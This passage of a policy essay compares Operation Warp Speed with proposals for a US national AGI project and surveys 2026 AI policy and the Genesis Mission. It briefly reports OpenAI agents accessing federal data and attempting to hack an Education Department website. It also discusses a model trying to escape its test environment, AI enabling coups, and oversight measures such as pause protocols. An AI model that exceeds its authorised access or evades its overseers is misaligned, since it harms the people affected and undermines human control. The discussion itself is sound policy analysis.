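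The government also helped the companies build and staff their factories. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had built the Manhattan Project's plants, oversaw construction at vaccine factories. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and the Defense Department was asked for 16 people to work in quality control at two plants until the manufacturers could hire their own.

By December 2020 officials had put priority ratings, like those Groves had used, on 18 supply contracts, which put vaccine makers ahead of other customers. By early 2021 the ratings were starting to keep supplies from producers of flu vaccine and other life-saving medicines, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). Health officials replied that worldwide demand was the main cause of the shortages.

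### Six vaccines and three technologies

More than a hundred vaccines were in development. According to the *7.30 OWS Briefing Transcript*, from July 2020, officials wanted candidates with early evidence of promise that could finish their final trials by the end of 2020 or early 2021. The companies also had to be able to make tens of millions of doses by then. Slaoui's team settled on two candidates from each of three technologies:

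- *mRNA vaccines* carry genetic instructions that cause a person's own cells to make a protein from the virus, which trains the immune system.
- *Viral-vector vaccines* use a different, harmless virus to deliver the instructions.
- *Protein vaccines*, the most traditional of the three, contain the protein itself and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

The government used *advance purchase*, which means agreeing to buy a product before anyone knows whether it works. The table shows the first production order the government placed with each company. Every order was for 100 million doses. The first four columns are from GAO.

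| Company | Technology | First production order | When the government paid | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020, $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | August 2020, $1.2 billion | At milestones | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | August 2020, $1 billion | At milestones | 27 February 2021 |
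| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | October 2020, $1.2 billion | At milestones | None |
| Novavax | Protein | July 2020, $1.6 billion | At milestones | July 2022 |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | July 2020, $1.8 billion | At milestones | None |

Moderna's and Pfizer's contracts divided the risk differently. Moderna was a small company, and in April 2020 it had received $430 million for clinical trials and other development work. Its production contract paid $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorized the vaccine by the end of January 2021. The government could cancel if the FDA never authorized the vaccine, but it would already have paid for the milestones Moderna had reached. Pfizer could afford to pay for its own development. It charged $19.50 a dose and would have received nothing if its vaccine had failed.

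Five of the six companies had started commercial-scale manufacturing by January 2021, when only two had an authorized vaccine. Starting early put money at risk but did not require skipping safety tests. Every company tested its vaccine on a few people before starting a large trial, and the companies aimed to enroll about 30,000 or more volunteers in each final trial. The first two vaccines were about 95% effective in those trials, with about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose.

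### Paying for vaccines that will probably fail

An example shows why the government might pay for six vaccines when it expects most to fail. Suppose each has a 20% chance of working, independent of the others, and costs $2 billion to test and manufacture early. Suppose also that having at least one that works would prevent $400 billion of harm.

| Vaccines funded | Cost | Chance that at least one works | Expected benefit |
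|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 20% | $80 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion | 36% | $144 billion |
| 4 | $8 billion | 59% | $236 billion |
| 6 | $12 billion | 74% | $295 billion |

If the government funds six vaccines, almost five will fail on average, so most of the $12 billion will go to products that nobody can use. The sixth is still worth funding because it costs $2 billion and raises the chance that at least one works from 67% to 74%, a gain worth about $26 billion. Testing the vaccines one at a time would be cheaper, because the government could stop after the first success. But if each took a year, the fourth would not be ready for four years.

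The $400 billion figure is invented, but it is close to a published estimate. Economists calculated that having Warp Speed's manufacturing capacity three months earlier would have reduced the pandemic's harm to the United States by $390 billion.

Two vaccine candidates that use the same technology may fail for the same reason, so their chances of success are not independent. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, estimated the chance of success for 20 candidates. The top four had a 28.8% chance each. If they had been independent, the chance that at least one worked would have been 74.3%, but three of them used the same technology, which reduced it to 63.1%. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 65.8%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6% chance.

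Some economists wanted far more candidates. In *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021*, testimony published by the Mercatus Center, one of them said his group had recommended that the world spend about $150 billion on roughly 18. In the model, going from the best six to all 20 raised the chance of success from 74.5% to 87.3%. Mango's reason for stopping at about six was that the vaccines needed different needles, syringes and dosing schedules, and he thought more of them would have made distribution too complicated.

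The government also had to decide whether to pay for attempts or only for success. In an example from D'Souza and colleagues, two companies must each spend $1 billion. One has a 50% chance of success and the other 10%. If the government pays only for success, the second company needs a $10 billion reward to break even. Offering both companies that reward would cost $6 billion on average, while covering their costs directly would take $2 billion. But companies that get their costs covered have less reason to succeed and may exaggerate what they spend. Warp Speed combined the two methods for every company except Pfizer, covering much of the cost in advance and promising to buy the doses.

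### How many doses arrived

Accounts of the program's target differ. *Trump's 'Operation Warp Speed' Aims to Rush Coronavirus Vaccine* (Armstrong and Jacobs, 2020) reported in April 2020 that the goal was enough doses for most Americans by the end of the year. The official goal the next month was to have only the first doses by January 2021. *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (Hall and Packard, 2022) describes the objective as 300 million *regimens*, or full courses, which is much more than 300 million doses. With a two-dose vaccine, 300 million doses are enough for only 150 million people.

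The program met the January target for first doses but was slow to supply large numbers of them. Officials had talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December. The table shows the counts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published at the time, which were incomplete because of reporting delays.

| Date | Doses distributed | Doses given |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2020 | 12.4 million | 2.8 million |
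| 15 January 2021 | 31.2 million | 12.3 million |
| 27 March 2021 | 180.6 million | 147.8 million |

Manufacturing was one cause of the delay. By the end of January, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million they had agreed to provide by the end of March. Production then grew quickly, and in April the government expected to have enough vaccine for 287 million people by the end of May, more than the country's 265 million adults. Hall and Packard, who both worked for the program, say it completed its mission by mid-2021, which was later than first hoped but still very fast.

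Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved vary widely. One study found that they prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospitalizations in the United States in their first ten months. Hall and Packard cite an estimate of 1.1 million deaths prevented by November 2021. The lower figure counts only deaths prevented among vaccinated people, while the higher one comes from a model that also accounts for slower spread of the virus. Both estimates measure the effect of the vaccines rather than of the program, and some vaccines would have arrived without it.

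Even a modest share of the lower figure would justify the program's cost. Most accounts put its budget at $18 billion, although Kadlec and Mango suggested totals of $26 billion to $30 billion. Even $30 billion is less than the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project.

### Why it worked

The science behind the vaccines was ready before the pandemic. In 2005 two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had found a way to alter mRNA that made it more useful in medicine. DARPA began work on mRNA vaccines in 2010 and gave Moderna about $25 million in 2013. By 2019 Moderna had promising results from an early trial of an mRNA vaccine against the chikungunya virus. Publicly funded scientists had also studied coronaviruses and learned how to stabilize the protein that the vaccines would copy. After Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, Moderna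 designed its vaccine in two days.

Nobody had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine, so success was far from certain. But the remaining work was mostly testing and production, as it had been for the bomb in late 1942. Mango said his colleagues were confident about the science and more worried about manufacturing, because making vaccine in a 2,000-liter tank is very different from making it in a 5-liter one. D'Souza and colleagues note that a crash program in the Second World War produced a flu vaccine in less than two years because scientists had been doing the groundwork since the 1930s, while programs for anthrax and other poorly understood diseases failed.

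The government also knew what it wanted and was ready to buy it. The FDA told companies what a vaccine had to achieve, and a fixed price per dose gave them a reason to make large quantities. Synthetic fuel producers had faced the risk of cheaper oil, but COVID-19 vaccines had no cheaper substitute in 2020. The government gave the shots away, so the companies did not have to persuade patients to pay.

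The same methods worked less well for COVID-19 treatments, which had less money and looser management. The government backed several antibody drugs and paid for production before trials ended, but the drugs soon became less effective as the virus evolved. The vaccines also protected less well against later variants. Warp Speed had aimed only at the original virus, which was sensible if a more ambitious vaccine would have taken longer.

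### Pfizer, secrecy and the last mile

The first authorized vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, was developed without money from Operation Warp Speed. BioNTech, a German company, had worked on mRNA for years and joined Pfizer on a COVID-19 vaccine before Warp Speed existed. The German government gave BioNTech $445 million. According to Econlib's *Lincicome on Industrial Policy*, Scott Lincicome and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute argue that this disproves the claim that the vaccines were a triumph of American industrial policy.

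Pfizer would probably have had a vaccine at about the same time without Operation Warp Speed. But the government's $1.95 billion order guaranteed Pfizer a customer, and in December 2020 the company's chief executive was asking the government for help getting scarce supplies. The program contributed much more to Moderna's vaccine. By April 2021 the government had ordered 300 million doses from each company, and Pfizer alone could not have supplied all of them that spring.

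Pfizer's independence also left the government with less information. Unlike the other five companies, Pfizer did not let officials into its factories. Michigan Public's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (August 2021) reported that Pfizer, 17 days before its first delivery deadline, was not going to meet it.

Critics also objected to the contracts. While companies were still testing the vaccines, Michigan Public's *How Operation Warp Speed's Big Vaccine Contracts Could Stay Secret* (2020) warned that flexible agreements can be less transparent than ordinary contracts and may give the public weaker rights to inventions it has helped pay for. In five of the six deals, a clause let the government have another manufacturer make the vaccine if the company gave up on it, but not if the company raised its price or had production problems.

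Hall and Packard answer that the program gave Congress and GAO unredacted contracts on request, and that officials eventually posted most of the large contracts online with few redactions. Groves allowed far less openness. But publishing the terms later did not help anyone who wanted to challenge them during the negotiations.

Planning was weakest for the last stage, vaccinating people once doses had been delivered. In September 2020 GAO recommended that the health department set a timetable for a national distribution plan. State and local officials later told GAO that they often did not know how many doses were coming or when. The CDC had made about $340 million available to help them prepare, but the department did not announce $140 million of it until 15 December, the day after vaccinations began. By the end of December the government had committed about $13 billion to the whole vaccine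 effort.

On 12 January 2021 Azar changed the federal plan and recommended opening vaccination to everyone over 65, before more doses were available and with little local preparation. Perna had already apologized in December for misinforming states about how many doses they would receive. The states share some responsibility. Their immunization officials had asked in June 2020 to keep using their own networks and had questioned whether military vaccinators would increase public confidence. American Affairs reports that 99% of shipments arrived on time and at the right temperature. Much of the early delay therefore came after delivery.

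Politics also damaged trust. In September 2020 Trump said a vaccine might arrive before "a very special day," meaning the November election. American Oversight's *The Rush for a Covid-19 Vaccine* accused the administration of putting speed and politics ahead of public health. The FDA's demand for about two months of safety data made authorization before the election practically impossible, which is good evidence that politics did not decide the date. Mango regretted that officials had said so little to the public about the vaccines in 2020. They had feared raising hopes in case the trials failed. By the end of 2021, 86% of American adults had received at least one shot, so early distrust did not prevent a very large first campaign.

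### After Warp Speed

The Biden administration dropped the name in January 2021 and closed the joint organization at the end of that year. D'Souza and colleagues write that it quickly became an ordinary bureaucracy after Slaoui left, and that the government struggled to coordinate vaccines for new variants. They doubt that officials could have kept up the emergency effort for long.

The success of Operation Warp Speed led to calls for similar programs for other problems, including Alzheimer's disease. D'Souza and colleagues think Alzheimer's is a poor fit, because it still needs more basic research and a company that found a cure would have plenty of paying customers anyway. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed using the program's methods again but warns that they do not suit every problem.

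The closest successor was Project NextGen, a $5 billion program that the Biden administration started in 2023 to develop better coronavirus vaccines and treatments. Diamond's *Don't call it Operation Warp Speed 2* quotes Ashish Jha, the White House coordinator, as saying that "different times and different goals" called for a new name. The public felt less urgency about NextGen, and its scientific goal was harder because the vaccines had to work against future variants. The program had not produced an authorized vaccine by the time Trump returned to office in January 2025.

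The new administration moved federal money away from mRNA. In May 2025 the health department canceled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine, and the administration committed $500 million to a broadly protective flu vaccine based on much older technology. *Trump Team's $500 Million Bet on Old Vaccine Technology Puzzles Scientists* (Allen, 2025) reported that the $500 million project was at an early stage and was one of more than 200 such efforts. Spending so much on one approach was the opposite of Slaoui's strategy.

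In August 2025 the department announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million and start no new ones. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. That criticism is fair for infection by new variants, but the vaccines protect strongly against severe illness and death. The department let a few late-stage contracts continue and said the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA, such as cancer treatment.

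## What the proposals for a national AGI project ask for

The best-known official call for a national AGI project is only a few lines long. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, urged Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. The Commission named a product but set no date, whereas Operation Warp Speed began with a product, a number of doses and a date. The Commission also did not specify in its recommendation who would be in charge.

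### What the Commission specified

The Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on relations with China, wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem."

Multiyear contracts would partly protect the program from the yearly budget fights that hurt fusion. The DX rating is harder to judge because the "ecosystem" could include chips, servers, transformers and cooling equipment. Groves used his top rating sparingly. If nearly everything in a data center has the top rating, suppliers can no longer use it to decide which order to fill first, and hospitals and power companies that need the same transformers have to wait.

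Both requests assume that private companies would do the work, so despite its name, the program would look more like a very large purchasing effort than Groves's organization. The Commission did not name a director or lead agency, or specify who would own the finished models or who would check their safety or the spending. It was more specific about other technologies on the same list. It wanted the health department to approve and oversee Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies, and the White House science office to draw up a supply chain plan for quantum technology.

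The goal is also somewhat unclear. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fail the second, so two officials could disagree by years about when the program had met its goal.

The chapter's key findings only partly support the case for a race. According to them, the United States leads in AI models, total computing power and, together with its allies, advanced chips, while China's results in AI are mixed. A country can lose a lead, so the recommendation is not unreasonable, but the findings better support protecting an advantage than starting an emergency program. Axios (2025) noted that the recommendation suited Washington, where both parties wanted to beat China and neither the administration nor Congress planned much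 regulation.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a program five months before the Commission asked for one. "The Project", a chapter in his widely read June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He said this was mainly a prediction about what officials would do, though he also thought they would be right to do it.

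He compared AI with COVID-19, which almost nobody in power took seriously in early March 2020. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. He expected AI to beat people with PhDs at problem solving by 2025 or 2026, and then to automate much of software engineering. He thought a scare would follow, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure or the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories. Officials would then ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and companies would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

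Aschenbrenner argued for the project on the premise that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would decide wars. He concluded that no chief executive should command it, just as none commands nuclear weapons. He also argued that private companies could not protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and he considered this reason nearly sufficient by itself. He expected competing companies to rush through the most dangerous stage of development, while a single project with a secure lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. He added that a government could form an alliance of democracies and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

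He thought the companies might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not expect the Army to hire the researchers. He didn't want to repeat the secrecy of the 1940s, and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He left it to others to work out how the rest of the project would be organized, and complained that hardly anyone was trying.

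In December 2026 the forecast still has two years to run. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a personal blog post reviewing the essays, Dubach found that by 21 May 2026 most of their predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of their political predictions were not on course. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and export controls had loosened.

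Aschenbrenner expected alarming incidents to push the government into taking control, and some have now happened. In September 2026 the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. So far the administration has asked companies for voluntary tests and internal audits rather than taking control. A worse incident could still change that quickly.

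### Rules for stopping

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes much of the organization that the Commission and Aschenbrenner left out. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks how to make centralization less dangerous if it happens. In her scenario, the government puts all AGI development into one project under its direct control, which is more extreme than a joint venture. She suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow this without formal nationalization if officials used it to claim most of the available computing power, though she notes that such a use of the law would be contested.

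Her report lists three priorities for the project, though it says there are four. The project should keep measuring how hard it is to *align* AI systems, which means making them behave as their developers intend. It should remain able to give up the race if the evidence shows that nobody can build AGI safely in time. It should also plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds, including how rivals could keep their sovereignty and have no reason to attack.

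The seven safety features turn these priorities into offices and rules, most of them based on something that already exists or once did.

| Feature | What it would do | A precedent she cites |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Require reports on a regular schedule, after set increases in computing power, and when a model shows a listed dangerous ability | CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence |
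| Pause protocols | Let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, with senior approval for longer pauses | The cord that stops a Toyota production line |
| Board oversight | Give civilian technical experts the legal power to block risky steps | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check compliance and another estimate the chance of catastrophe | The special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction |
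| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises, including theft of a model or a coup from inside the project | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI | A 1988 US-Soviet experiment in measuring nuclear tests |
| Automated research plan | Limit the authority of AI researchers and how much they may speed up the work | OpenAI's abandoned plan to use AI for alignment research |

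The board has the most power. Before each major step, such as starting to train a model or using it inside the project, the technical team would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the step is acceptably safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board voted to let it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to write this authority into law, because the existing safety board for nuclear weapons facilities can only make recommendations. JIEDDO's history supports her on this point, since its managers sidelined an internal watchdog whose findings they disliked.

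The proposal would let one person stop the work but require a senior official to approve any pause of more than about an hour. A junior engineer may be the first to notice that a model is trying to escape its test environment, and waiting for permission could take too long. Longer pauses need approval because an engineer could also use a false alarm to sabotage the project.

She also worries about AI systems that help build their successors. If these systems made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. She therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

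Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a project following her rules would probably have to pause, because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's. This is a strength of the design if the danger is as great as she fears. It is also politically awkward, because a Congress that had just funded a race would have to accept a board that could stop it.

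### The Apollo alternative

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the case for a very large national program but reject the Manhattan Project as its model. Matt Chessen works on AI policy at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They object that the bomb had one use and one user, while AGI would be useful almost everywhere. In their view, the country that used AGI best would gain the most from it, and that might not be the country that invented it.

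Public trust is central to their argument. They blame the slow growth of American nuclear power partly on its association with the bomb, and think a secret military AGI project would make people suspicious of AI in the same way. They also doubt that the United States could outbuild China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

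Their program would be public and civilian. It would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for applications in health care, education and government. It would also support research that companies neglect, including safety research, and build shared data resources and power plants. Diplomats would try to keep competition with China from becoming dangerous.

Much of this is sensible, but it is not much like Apollo. Chessen and Martell's proposal has at least seven goals and depends on millions of users, whereas NASA had one goal and one customer. Their own comparison with the local offices that taught farmers new methods fits better, and Mowery and colleagues had recommended the same model for climate technology. Aschenbrenner responds to the argument about adoption by saying that civilian uses can follow military ones, as Boeing's first passenger jet followed its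 bombers. That is possible, but it would delay the benefits until the government decided that the danger had passed.

The table compares the four proposals on the points that mattered most in earlier programs.

| | Commission | Situational Awareness | Hastings-Woodhouse | Chessen and Martell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands | Not specified | Government officials, some confirmed by the Senate | Project leaders under the president, within limits set by a board | Civilians; no agency named |
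| Who pays | Congress, through multiyear contracts | Mostly Congress, with trillions of dollars | The government; no amount given | The government; no budget given |
| Who owns the models | Not specified | Left open; the government keeps military uses | Government control; legal ownership left open | Not specified |
| Who oversees | Not specified | Congress; details left open | The board, auditors and a risk team | Not specified |
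| When it ends | When the country has AGI; no date | No date; private development resumes after the danger passes | No date; it may stop before reaching AGI | No date |

None of the four proposals sets an end date. The Manhattan Project had none either, but the end of the war forced Congress to decide what to do with it. An AGI project may never reach a similar point, because each model could be used to build a better one.

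### Would rivals let it happen?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case against an AGI race in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes that rivals won't try to stop it. China would have reason to try, they argued, because the United States could dominate China if the project succeeded, and China would suffer along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of their system.

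A rival could spy on the project, then use cyberattacks to spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centers. The three authors called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it could keep the peace, because no country would expect a sudden bid for dominance to succeed. A giant government computing site would be hard to hide and would look like such a bid.

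Supporters of a project can answer that private companies are building giant computing sites anyway, with less protection. China would fear what a system can do and would have little reason to care whether a company or the Energy Department owned it. Aschenbrenner expected sabotage and possibly open attack, and considered this a reason to put the government in charge of defense. To time sabotage well, China would also need to know when an American project was close to success, and it might act too late or attack over a false alarm.

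The objection is therefore stronger against racing than against government ownership, and it applies most directly to the Commission, whose recommendation used the word "racing." Chessen and Martell think a peaceful, scientific program would reduce the danger. That might help a little, but a rival would still consider the program's computing power. Apollo was also part of a contest with the Soviet Union.

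False beliefs about rivals could be as harmful as provoking them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken estimates of German progress had made them less cautious. She would therefore separate the people who track China's progress from the people building AGI, because the builders would benefit from reports that China was close behind.

### One project or several?

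Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined centralization in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (December 2024). It found the effects on racing and security unclear, and leaned against a single project mainly because it could concentrate power.

Merging the American companies would end the race among them, which could leave more time for safety. But the merger could also speed up the race with China by alarming Chinese leaders and giving the American side more money and computing power. The net effect depends on which race puts more pressure on developers to hurry.

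It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and protect a national project, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, a single well-guarded site is appealing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that spies have an independent 30% chance of stealing the best model from each of four companies. They then have a 76% chance of stealing at least one. A single project would be safer even if spies concentrated on it and had a 60% chance of success. But the government could also help protect each company separately, and a merged project would hold a more valuable secret. Soviet spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos despite Groves's security.

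Forethought worries that a single project would concentrate power, because competing developers limit one another. If one company puts political conditions on its models or tries to use them to gain control, customers and officials can switch to another company's. If a single project had far better AI than anyone else, few outside rivals could stop the people running it.

Aschenbrenner sees more danger in private companies than in the government. He argues that courts, elections and constitutional limits have restrained the American government for centuries, while AI laboratories' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. He adds that citizens already trust the government with enough weapons to destroy the country, and that nobody thinks private companies should have nuclear arsenals to balance it.

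This is a serious reply, but AGI could weaken one of the restraints Aschenbrenner lists, which is that generals can refuse illegal orders. In a footnote to the same chapter of Situational Awareness, he warns that a chief executive who attempted a coup might not need the employees' cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. A president whose AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials might not need their cooperation either. Laws restrain a government partly because it needs many people to carry out its orders, and AGI could remove that need in a public project as easily as in a private one.

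Aschenbrenner wanted a sane chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, but Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the American chain ends with one person. The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Gibbons also worries about the power of individual AI executives, so she is not defending the status quo. Her argument suggests that moving control from a company to the White House would still leave too much power with one person unless someone else could block that person's decisions.

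Hastings-Woodhouse's plan partly answers this, since its board could block unsafe training and its geopolitics division would prepare for an attempted coup inside the project. But the board would judge only technical safety and would have no say over how the government used a safe system. Her report does not cover the wider problem of concentrated power, which is Forethought's main objection to the kind of project she describes.

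### Buying AI without taking over the companies

Governments also have the simpler option of buying what private companies make. The United States gets most of its aircraft, missiles and satellites this way. Even the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the atomic bomb, came from Boeing. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that the US government was more likely to gain control of AI gradually, through contracts, security rules and other policies, than by nationalizing the laboratories.

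The evidence since then mostly supports this view, because the armed forces were able to get the technology without owning a laboratory. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security.

Aschenbrenner would partly agree, since his joint venture also relies on contracts. He described it as unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them keep a finished one. The dispute is therefore about whether AGI is more like a bomber or a warhead. Both comparisons are flawed. An AI company can keep using a model it sells to the government, whereas Boeing does not keep flying the planes it sells to the Air Force. AI companies can also sell their models to millions of ordinary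 customers, which nobody does with warheads.

Others reject government control on principle. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. The pattern is real, but it does not show that such calls are always wrong. Governments do not allow private ownership of nuclear weapons, for example. Thierer's argument is more persuasive against government ownership of an entire general-purpose industry than against government control of particular dangerous uses.

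Another form of public ownership came up in 2026, when Trump talked about the government taking equity in AI companies. This surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. Shares could give taxpayers part of the profits, but a minority stake would not let the government direct research, so it would not by itself create a national project.

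### What Washington chose in 2026

The Trump administration spent most of 2026 looking for a role in AI development without taking control of it. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order explicitly ruled out treating this request as a license requirement. The order's text in the Federal Register (2026) makes it US policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector."

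Trump went further in September and called for leaving AI "exactly where it is." Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this even with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord includes outside as well as internal reviews, but Trump described it as companies policing themselves (Scripps News, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

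The same week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members would include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group's job is to make policy, not to start a project like Aschenbrenner's. It has 120 days, so its recommendations should arrive in early 2027.

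For *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Curi (2026) interviewed the group's co-chair, Scott Kupor, who also runs the federal personnel office. Kupor warned against rules based on "a static set of knowledge" and said one result might be to divide AI regulation among several agencies. Within the administration, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had encouraged some oversight, while the Pentagon official Emil Michael and the investor David Sacks feared that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Officials had already used a voluntary Commerce Department process to review top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

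Kupor also said "we need to win," so the administration shares the Commission's aim but disagrees about how to achieve it. It expects private companies to win. The Genesis Mission, its main program under the Manhattan Project slogan, applies AI to scientific research and does not take over the companies' work on AGI.

RAND proposed a more cautious strategy in 2026, called "Freedom of Action", which Clark (2026) summarized in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Nobody knows how the next stage of AI will unfold, so RAND wants the government to spend money now on keeping its options open. The government would learn to monitor advanced AI and the computing power behind it, develop ways to verify international agreements, train expert regulators and prepare emergency plans. It could then start a national project later, or agree with China to slow down. The plan's weakness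 is that an emergency might come before the preparations are finished.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, according to the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would create a national AGI project.

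The bills differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, nearly the opposite of what the Commission asked Congress to do two years earlier.

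## What the US government has built for AI under the same slogan: the Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, a year after the Commission asked Congress for a race to AGI, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." But he left out much of what a crash program usually has. He gave the Genesis Mission no budget of its own, no priority rating for its suppliers and no control over other agencies' money.

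Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been describing AI as a second Manhattan Project since early 2025. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration also compared Genesis with Apollo when the order came out. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE’s Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*, Rick Stevens, who oversees computing research at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, compared the mission's urgency to the bomb project's, citing global competition and rapid advances in AI. Unlike most who call for a new Manhattan Project, the department has a historical link to the original, since Argonne grew out of the wartime laboratory where Fermi achieved the first chain reaction.

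### What the order set up

The main task is to build a shared computing system, the American Science and Security Platform. It would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories.

A scientist looking for a new reactor alloy might use it to train a model on decades of federal test results. The model would propose a thousand alloys, which she would simulate on a supercomputer. She would send the best twenty to a robotic laboratory to be made and tested, and the results would go back into the model for the next round. Officials hope that such loops will cut the time to a solution from years to months, according to the Department of Energy's fact sheet *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team*.

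The order also required a list of at least 20 national challenges on which to try the platform. The Department of Energy chose 26, and Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reported that the department paired each with a proposed use of AI. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* includes challenges in manufacturing, buildings, biotechnology and critical minerals.

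Companies and universities take part by signing agreements with the department. By February 2026, 24 organizations had signed (Cummings, 2026, *DOE Unveils 26 AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission, Signs 24 Partners*). A separate consortium grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of IBM's research division, directs the program.

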